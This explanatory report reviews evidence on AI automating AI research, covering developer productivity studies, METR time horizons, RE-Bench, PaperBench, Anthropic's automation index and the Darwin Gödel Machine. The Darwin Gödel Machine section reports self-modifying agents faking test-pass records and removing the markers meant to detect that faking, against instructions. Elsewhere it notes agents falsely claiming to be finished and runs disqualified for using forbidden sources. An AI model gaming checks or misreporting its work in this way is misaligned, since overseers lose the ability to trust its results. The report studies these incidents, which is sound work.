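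In code repositories from before 2022, adopting AI raised output by a statistically insignificant 12%, compared with 44% in newer repositories. This fits with the slowdown METR found on old, complex projects, and suggests that the two studies conflict less than their headline figures do. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable for AI. It set no limit on spending, and the monthly cost of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The researchers therefore describe their estimates as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

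### Why activity rises more than finished output

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source programmers share code, through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work alone until a task is done. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

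| What the study counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases of finished software rose by 30%. Judging these developers' output by lines of code alone would therefore suggest a much larger effect from AI than the modest improvement in releases.

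Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, such as checking and design decisions. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, while human effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then rises by the factor

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and σ is how easily extra material from the previous stage can replace effort at the next. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. This σ is low, meaning that extra unreviewed code does little to replace the work of reviewing it. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, multiplying the output of one stage by 2.8 multiplies the next by 1.24, and even an infinite increase would multiply it by only 1.26. Once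 code is plentiful, writing more of it has almost no effect until a later stage changes.

At He and colleagues' company, for example, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. Reversals of merged changes didn't become more common, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but this count would miss working code that will be hard to maintain.

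The company's response also shows a limit of the model, because human effort at each stage doesn't have to stay fixed. People can move from writing code to reviewing it, and AI can do some of the reviewing. How far this can go depends on how well AI reviews code.

The 30% figure also has limitations. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately. Anything else that changed during the year could therefore look like an effect of AI. Counting releases would also miss any increase in how much developers put into each one, but data from four app marketplaces don't suggest a large hidden gain. New apps became more common in most of them, while total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any.

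The last of these bottlenecks may not matter to AI companies, because they can benefit from code they write for their own research without attracting app users. But the review bottleneck does affect them. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company reports that human code review has become a new constraint on its work.

### What people in AI research estimate

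For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. Two thought that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain descriptions, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between. All eight expected automation to concentrate on writing and debugging code rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

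Eight interviews are too few to represent the field, but they are a useful record of what seemed plausible before coding agents became common. The most cautious forecast now looks too low if today's researchers are even roughly right about their own gains.

Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked both how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created, because the answers can differ. For example, a researcher who spends an hour using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken two days by hand is about 16 times as fast on that task. But if the dashboard is worth only an hour of the researcher's time, and nobody would have built it without AI, the gain in value is zero.

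METR's *Featured Research* says that the median respondent to its survey on AI tools reported creating 1.4 to 2 times as much value, but adds that there are reasons to doubt a gain that large. Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, an article on an investors' site, gives the median estimate for speed as 3 times and reports that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. People who like AI tools were probably more willing to answer the long survey.

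METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) also examined its own staff's use of Claude Code in January 2026. It estimated that seven technical employees worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they did with it. METR considers this a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower, because people choose which tasks to give an agent and do other work without one.

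The highest typical estimate comes from Anthropic. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much as they would without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most extras such as dashboards. Anthropic expects the true figure to be "somewhat lower", partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate the benefit of AI.

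### Can both be right?

These results are easier to compare as multiples of what people would do without AI. For the trials, the multiple is the time taken without AI divided by the time taken with it.

| Evidence | Tools | What it measures | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | 2022 autocomplete | Speed on one small program | 2.3 |
| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 agents | Speed on familiar projects | 0.84 |
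| METR, returning developers | Late 2025 agents | Speed on tasks they submitted | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.6) |
| METR, new developers | Late 2025 agents | Speed on tasks they submitted | 1.04 (0.9 to 1.2) |
| He and colleagues | Agents up to April 2026 | Pull requests | 1.46 |
| Demirer and colleagues | All three generations | Releases | 1.3 |
| METR's survey | Early 2026 | Value, as workers judge it | 1.4 to 2 |
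| Anthropic's poll | Mythos Preview | Output, as staff judge it | About 4 |

The 0.84 from METR's first trial can't refute the 4 estimated by Anthropic's staff, because the developers in the trial used models from a year earlier and Anthropic's researchers have different jobs. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of an hour and a half with about 50% success, and that Claude Opus 4.6, which came out before Mythos Preview, could do the same with 12-hour tasks. Anthropic's staff also build the tools they use, and probably use them more effectively than an open-source developer with a few weeks of practice. Much of their code is also recent, and the field evidence suggests that AI helps most with recent code.

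But nobody at Anthropic did the same work without AI for comparison. The respondents had to imagine it, and the first METR trial shows how wrong such estimates can be. Developers in that trial thought AI had reduced their time to 0.80 of what it would have been, when it had increased it to 1.19, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers made an error of the same size, the true multiple would be about 2.7. There is no strong reason to expect the same error, though. Peng and colleagues' freelancers underestimated their speed, and a big gain may be easier to notice than a small one. However, Anthropic's staff have an obvious interest in believing that their product works.

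A real gain at Anthropic by early 2026 therefore seems likely, though a fourfold gain is doubtful. The pattern in the field studies adds to the doubt, because if people notice how quickly code appears more than how long it waits for review, their estimates will be closer to the top of Demirer and colleagues' table than to the bottom.

### A trial that could settle it

The best test would be a trial inside an AI company. The company could randomly assign researchers to work for two months either with its newest model or without AI. Before being assigned, each researcher would write down what they planned to achieve. Afterwards, judges who didn't know who had used AI would assess the results. Both groups would need the same amount of computing power, or gains from running more experiments might look like gains from AI.

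This wouldn't take many people if the gain is as large as staff believe. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × (*s*/*d*)² people, where *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output and *d* is the logarithm of the gain. If *s* is 1, so that a researcher one standard deviation above average produces 2.7 times as much as the average one, detecting a fourfold gain would take about 8 people per group, and detecting a twofold gain would take about 33.

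Lost output is a bigger obstacle. If the poll is right, everyone in the group without AI would lose three-quarters of their output for two months, at a company competing to release the next model. Many would refuse, as METR's developers did when offered $50 an hour. Those who agreed would still use code that colleagues had written with AI, which would make the gain from AI look smaller. The company might also have a new model by the time it had analysed the results.

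METR is considering several compromises. Short, intensive and perhaps better-paid experiments might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving all participants the same fixed tasks would stop them from withholding tasks that suit AI, but would make the experiment somewhat artificial, like the Copilot trial. Assigning each person to one condition for all their tasks, as in the trial above, would partly solve the problem of selective withholding but lead to more refusals.

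A company could more easily randomise the order in which its researchers get each new model. Nobody would have to give up AI, and the delay could be a few weeks. He and colleagues recommend staggered rollouts to separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience. Such a trial would measure how much a new model speeds up research compared with the one before it. It couldn't test the figure of four, which compares Mythos Preview with no AI, but the comparison between successive models matters more for recursive self-improvement, because each generation would have to increase the speed at which people or AI systems build the next.

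## Tests of AI systems on AI research tasks

Tests of AI systems on research work range from narrow tasks, such as making one program run faster, to broad ones, such as writing a paper. The best systems now beat skilled people on many narrow tasks but do much worse on open-ended ones, where nobody has decided beforehand how to measure success.

### Tasks with a score to beat

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR introduced in 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on seven engineering problems from machine learning. One of them is to write a fast kernel for prefix sums, which are running totals (the prefix sums of 3, 1 and 4 are 3, 4 and 8). The person or agent starts with a slow version and can use a scoring program to time each attempt. If *t* is the running time, the score is

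(log *t*start − log *t*) / (log *t*start − log *t*ref)

where *t*start is the time of the slow version and *t*ref that of a good solution that an expert wrote in advance. Suppose the slow version takes 16 milliseconds and the expert's takes 1. A kernel that takes 4 milliseconds then scores 0.5, and anything faster than the expert's scores above 1.

Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. A time budget could cover several attempts, and only the best one counted. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent, so agents gained much less than people from extra time. One agent in 2024 wrote a faster prefix-sum kernel than any of the experts did.

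METR later added RE-Bench's tasks to the larger set it uses to measure time horizons. The best models of 2026 usually succeed on tasks in that set that take a person eight hours, so they probably reach METR's pass mark on most of RE-Bench too. However, this is inferred from results on the whole set, and reaching the pass mark doesn't show whether people would still outperform the models with 32 hours.

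Anthropic runs a similar test every time it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

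It warns against reading these multiples as real training speed-ups, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A 52-fold gain means that the final program takes under 2% of the original running time, so at least 98% of that time was avoidable. Nobody would train an expensive model with code that wasteful, and Google's AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The test does show that models improved greatly in a year on the same task. Opus 4's gain equals between one and two halvings of the running time, and Mythos Preview's equals between five and six. We don't know how many halvings a person would manage in a month.

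Code that people have already optimised is much harder to improve. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a recent record-holding version of the code and up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5.5 made the code about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

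METR used this contest to compare the cost of AI and human work. It concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates that people need roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. A person is better value only above that budget. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR stresses that its figure for human work is very uncertain, but RE-Bench showed the same pattern, with agents doing relatively well on small budgets and falling behind on large ones.

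The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. That is a respectable result, since the people METR interviewed said that most human effort in the contest also goes into ideas that fail.

### Reproducing published research

Researchers often have to reproduce a paper's results before they can build on it. CORE-Bench tests an easier version of this task by giving the agent the paper's own code and data to run. The top agent of 2024 scored 21% on the hardest tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that a model released in late 2025 scored 78%, and that the maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

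In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to repeat the experiments in 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference, writing all the software from scratch. They estimate that each paper would take a human expert at least several days. When an agent finishes, they run its program on a fresh computer so that the agent can't just type in the published numbers.

To score attempts, OpenAI's researchers worked with an original author of each paper to write a tree of requirements. The tree splits the paper's main results into smaller and smaller parts, until each can be marked pass or fail. The score for each larger part is the weighted average of the parts directly below it. For example, if a paper has two main results with weights of 3 and 1, an agent that scores 50% on the first and 100% on the second gets (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4, or 62.5%, overall. The trees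 contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements in total. A language model marks them, because a human expert would need tens of hours to mark a single attempt.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score in the main experiment, 21.0%. Agents also get credit for code that looks correct, even if it fails when run, so this score doesn't mean that it reproduced a fifth of the findings. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full test and 43.4% on a simplified version that grades only the code.

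Scores also depended a lot on the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model. Most models stopped early, often claiming that they had finished. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and told the models to work in small steps, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. These changes reversed the two models' ranking, although they had little to do with research.

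Eight people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning attempted some of the papers, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The agent was ahead at first but made little progress after its first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and overtook the agent after about a day.

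Scores on PaperBench have risen far less than those on CORE-Bench. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports average scores of 33.73% for its own best system and 29.45% for OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5. A different language model graded the work, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the 21.0% score from 2025. The choice of scaffold still mattered, since the same underlying models scored only 19% to 23% with the simple scaffolds from the original study.

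### METR's time horizon

It is hard to compare a score on one of these tests with a score on another. METR's solution is to put many tasks, mostly in software, on a single scale. It measures how long skilled people take to complete each task, then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

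The number *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. The horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work. The AI may finish the task much sooner.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the horizons of the first five models below.

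| Model | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a working week |

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, models would take about 15 months to progress from 5 hours to 66. To make an estimate, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. It failed so few that one lucky or unlucky run on a long task could change the estimate. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact. METR could give only a lower limit for Mythos Preview,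 which it tested later.

METR added longer tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information for both the GPT-6 Astra value in the table and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That roughly fits the earlier figures, since going from 12 hours in February to 40 in September would take a doubling every four months.

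Timing people is less practical on longer tasks. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its 2025 trial, timing one person on one week-long task would cost $6,000, and a reliable average needs several people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for the new tasks as estimates. If models keep improving at this rate, METR will soon need tasks that take months, and few people would agree to do them just to provide a comparison.

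The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that METR's tasks remain hard for models if the bar is 80% or 95% success. On the curve above, if *b* is 1, a value chosen for illustration, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of 3 hours at 80% and 38 minutes at 95%.

Marcus is right that these agents are not like a dependable employee who can work alone for 12 hours. But a research team can make good use of an agent that succeeds half the time if checking the work takes much less time than doing it, because the team can rerun the agent after a failure. Anthropic also notes that the 80% horizon, though shorter, has followed a similar trend to the 50% horizon, so reliability has been improving too.

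### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment more directly. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session it found a moment when the researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

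Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. In a repeat of the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

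A simple calculation combines the two results. Suppose researchers go astray in a fraction *p* of their decisions and make a strong move in the rest. If the 20% also holds for Mythos Preview, its suggestion would beat the researcher's in a share of decisions equal to

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

This reaches one half only when *p* is above 0.68. So always letting the model overrule the researcher would help only if the researcher was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, which seems unlikely for experts. The model could still be useful as a second opinion if someone can tell which of its objections to take seriously.

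The judge was a Claude model, so it might favour suggestions that resemble its own. It also had to guess how an untried path would have turned out. The low score on strong moves is mildly reassuring, because a judge that always preferred Claude's answers would not have given it.

### Whole projects

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents ran a research project from start to finish. They investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared results with one another and tried again.

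The project had a built-in score. The floor is how well the weak model does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The score is the fraction of the gap that a method closes when the strong model learns from the weak one instead:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the floor and ceiling accuracy in about a week. The AI agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the researchers' method would reach 64.6% accuracy and the agents' 79.4%.

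This result is striking, even though the agents had far more working time than two people have in a week. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where Anthropic would want to use it. The method may have worked well in the test for reasons specific to that setting, which is a common risk when a search tries many ideas against one score. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

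The AI Scientist, an earlier system from Sakana AI and university collaborators, generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes a paper. In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call this "an early proof of concept". That cautious description seems about right, because workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, people had picked the three papers from a larger batch, and reviewers judge a paper mostly by reading it, without repeating the experiments.

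Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the same questions and starting point as two human teams that were preparing papers for NeurIPS, another major conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't have found the answers in its training data or online. It worked for six days and did substantial engineering, but the human teams rejected both of its papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

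The judges had spent months on the same questions, which made them well qualified to spot a weak argument but perhaps also hard to please. By contrast, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that human reviewers rated papers by another system, ScientistTwo, on a par with accepted conference papers. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two projects, so their results can't show how often an agent would fail, but they do show that an agent can do a lot of engineering and still produce research that experts in the subject don't want.

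For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of METR's own work. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike the agents in these tests, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself, in a limited sense. Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia introduced it in May 2025. It relies on tests of its changes, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine relies on proofs.

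It starts with a simple coding agent. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* and Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, describe the loop:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, which at first holds only the starting agent.
2. That agent reads the records of its own attempts at programming problems and proposes a change to its own code, such as a new tool.
3. It makes the change, which produces a new agent.
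4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
5. If the new agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the system may pick it in a later round.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage instead of rewriting the file, and produce several solutions and choose the best. Sakana AI found that these changes also helped when it swapped in a different language model.

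To find out what each part of the method contributed, the researchers ran versions without it. Li and colleagues collect the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Version | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20% |
| Full system | 50% |
| Without self-improvement: improved agents don't make the later changes | 39% |
| Without the archive | 23% |

The third row is the most informative about recursive self-improvement. The system gained 19 points without using its improved agents to make later changes, and another 11 points when it did use them. Recursion therefore accounts for a little over a third of the total gain.

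The archive mattered even more, because some of the changes that led to the best agent first produced agents that scored worse than their parents. A system that built only on its latest agent would have struggled to use those changes.

This is only partly self-improvement, because the language model making the changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept the same learned weights throughout. A better scaffold helps a model use the abilities it already has but doesn't teach it anything new, so the gains would presumably run out at some point. New models have had a larger effect. Anthropic says that scores on SWE-bench went from low single digits to saturation in two years. The system does not improve the training of its own model, which Sakana AI leaves to future work.

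People also chose the test problems and wrote the loop, including the rule for picking agents from the archive. The system couldn't modify the loop. Sakana AI argues that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, because both involve editing code. The 11 points support this to some extent. But only 51.3% of the new agents kept the basic ability to edit code, which the next round depended on. Eurisko had the same weakness four decades earlier and, unlike this system, had no reliable way to test changes and discard the bad ones.

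The system also cheated, as Eurisko did. Sometimes an agent wrote a false record of running and passing its tests, and later relied on it. The researchers then created a score that penalised false records and asked the system to raise its score. In several cases an agent solved the problem honestly. In others, an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false records, against explicit instructions. The researchers caught this because they could trace every change.

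### Why a fixed score helps

Agents do best in these tests when the score is fixed in advance and they can check it as they work. Two studies in 2026 gave Claude agents real research questions and days of working time. In the supervision study, the agents had a score to raise and far surpassed two researchers. The agent in Kirgis and colleagues' projects had no such score, and its papers failed. An older model is unlikely to explain the failure, since Kirgis and colleagues published three months later, but the studies also differed in their subjects and judges.

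Part of the explanation is that a score turns many cheap attempts into one good result. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, then the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

If each attempt at a task has an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will succeed. A reliable score lets you pick out a successful attempt, so your chance of ending up with a good result is also 92%. If you have to choose an attempt at random, it is still 5%. An agent can make 50 attempts much more easily than a person can, so it gains more from having a score.

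PaperBench supports this explanation. Its requirements are fixed but hidden from the agents, so an agent has to work out what a complete reproduction needs and can't check its progress against the marking scheme. Scores on PaperBench have risen much more slowly than those in Anthropic's speed test, where the model can time every version it writes.

Training probably matters as well. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a program can check, which is harder to do for choosing a research direction. If so, tasks that are easy to test are also easy to train for, and benchmarks will tend to cover the tasks that AI does best.

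There are exceptions to this pattern. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, even though finding a fault usually has a clear right answer and experienced researchers can complete the tasks in hours or days. AI systems may also be able to learn judgment. Performance on the next-step test improved from 51% to 64% within about five months, on decisions with no fixed score for the model to check.

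### What the tests leave out

METR itself lists ways its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, and the AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to conserve a scarce resource, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses this list as part of his case that the time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace skilled workers.

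These differences matter in AI research. If an agent can try an idea in five minutes on one chip, it can make a hundred attempts in a working day, and a bad idea wastes almost no time or computing power. If the same idea needs a thousand chips for a week, the team might be able to test only two or three ideas a month, and most of the skill lies in choosing which ones. That choice also affects colleagues who wanted the same chips. An agent's score on a test made up of short, small experiments depends far more on speed than on this kind of choice.

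Real projects also change as people learn more. Lee points out that it may be unclear which task needs doing, that goals can shift partway through, and that people may disagree about whether the work was done well. Whoever writes a benchmark task has to settle all of this in advance, and has therefore already done some of the research by finding a question that has an answer and a way to recognise it.

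Test scores can also exaggerate what AI systems can do. Most of the papers in PaperBench have code online that a later model may have seen in training. Agents weren't allowed to look it up, but Starace and colleagues still disqualified 10 of 646 runs for using forbidden sources.

But Witkin goes too far in dismissing the time horizon. A model that fails a clear, self-contained ten-minute task won't manage a vague week-long one, so rising scores remove some reasons for doubting that AI can do research. The scores are also useful for comparing models on the same tasks, which is how Anthropic recommends interpreting its own speed test.

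Tests can also understate what AI contributes. In most of them the agent works alone, whereas a researcher at an AI company can correct an agent after an hour and let it continue. With a person supplying the judgment it lacks, a model might contribute far more than its score on a whole project suggests. Scores also become outdated quickly. For example, PaperBench's comparison with people used o1, a model from 2024.

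Researchers disagree about which of these errors is larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. Even if he is right about task length, a researcher who gives an agent many short tasks a day could still get a lot more done.

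## What company records show

Google and Anthropic report that AI now writes most of their new code, and Anthropic reports that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI R&D. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that AI builds models without people.

### Who writes the code

In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Chan and colleagues cite an early 2026 figure of 50% from Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google has since reported 75%.

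The way a company counts AI-written code can affect the reported share as much as the year does. In June 2024, four months before Pichai's statement, Google engineers reported that AI completed as many characters of code as developers typed. This puts the AI's share at 50%, excluding code that developers copied and pasted. If a developer types 100 characters, accepts 100 from an AI tool and pastes 200, the AI's share is 50% without the pasted text and 25% with it.

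The share of code written by AI started lower at Anthropic and rose faster. Before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that staff merged into Anthropic's software. By May 2026 it wrote over 80%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic announcement from November that puts the share above 90%.

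Anthropic counts the lines merged into its production software that it can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have estimated Claude's share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code, which this count leaves out. The tracing also misses some of Claude's lines, and ordinary code-generating programs produce some of the rest, so people probably type well under a fifth of the total.

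The eightfold rise in code per engineer between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 allows a rough check on this. If people had typed all of the remaining 20%, each engineer would have written 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times their 2024 output by hand, while also directing agents. That is hard to believe, especially since one employee reported writing no code for about five months.

Anthropic reports an eightfold increase in output per engineer in 2026, compared with 2024 in one passage and with 2021 to 2025 in another. Output was flat until 2024 and then rose, so the average for 2021 to 2025 should be higher than the 2024 figure, and the two increases can't both be exactly eightfold. This discrepancy probably matters less than how much a line of code is worth. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Code has also become plentiful outside Anthropic.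 GitHub recorded about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

### From lines of code to research output

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code still implies a large gain in research output. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before.

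A simplified version of the calculation shows why someone might think so. Suppose coding used to take a fraction *s* of a researcher's time, and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. By Amdahl's law, even free, instant code can then raise research output by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *s*)

and a researcher who doesn't waste effort will produce more code by the same factor, not a larger one. If *s* is one half, code output can only double. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken seven-eighths of the time, which seems too high for research.

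A more plausible explanation is that extra code can partly replace other work. A researcher might run ten quick tests, for example, instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with the formula

output = codeˢ × (other work)¹⁻ˢ

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8ˢ, which is about 2.8 if *s* is one half and 2 if *s* is one third.

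Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. A LessWrong commenter objected that faster coding lets a team check more product ideas at lower cost, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. The assumption about quality also looks weak, because Anthropic's staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and do long-postponed clean-up that nobody would otherwise have done. That code is probably worth less than the rest.

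### Agents in model development

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and called it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

A model can't help with the training that produces its first usable version, so the early versions must have helped with later stages. People decided to build the model and where to use it. OpenAI didn't estimate how much longer the work would have taken without the model, so its statement could describe anything from a useful assistant (level 2 on Epoch AI's scale) to an agent that led whole repairs (level 4).

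Anthropic describes one such repair, which began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and people would normally have needed two or three days. The repair fits level 4 because the engineer set the goal and Claude found the method.

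In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to this work for that long, so four years is not the time Claude saved.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

A company can always find a few impressive examples. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index to estimate how much of the work AI does overall. The method has four main steps:

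1. Anthropic took a sample of its staff and collected about 15,000 tasks from their work.
2. It sorted the tasks into 542 groups, or about 28 tasks per group on average.
3. Claude rated how far AI carried out the work, from AL0 to AL5.
4. Anthropic checked Claude's ratings against the views of employees.

Pistillo and colleagues report that in August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, AI's role was rated "collaborates" or higher on over 90%, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. The other rows in the table can be calculated from these figures by subtraction.

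| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
| --- | --- |
| AL5, autonomous | None |
| AL4, leads | 26% |
| AL3, collaborates | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than 10% |

So in most of the work, a person still planned the steps. The share at AL4 had been under 1% in February.

It is an obvious weakness that Claude rates its own contribution. Suppose it recognises all the work that it really led, but also wrongly gives that rating to a fraction *f* of everything else. If the true share is *x*, the index shows

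*x* + *f*(1 − *x*)

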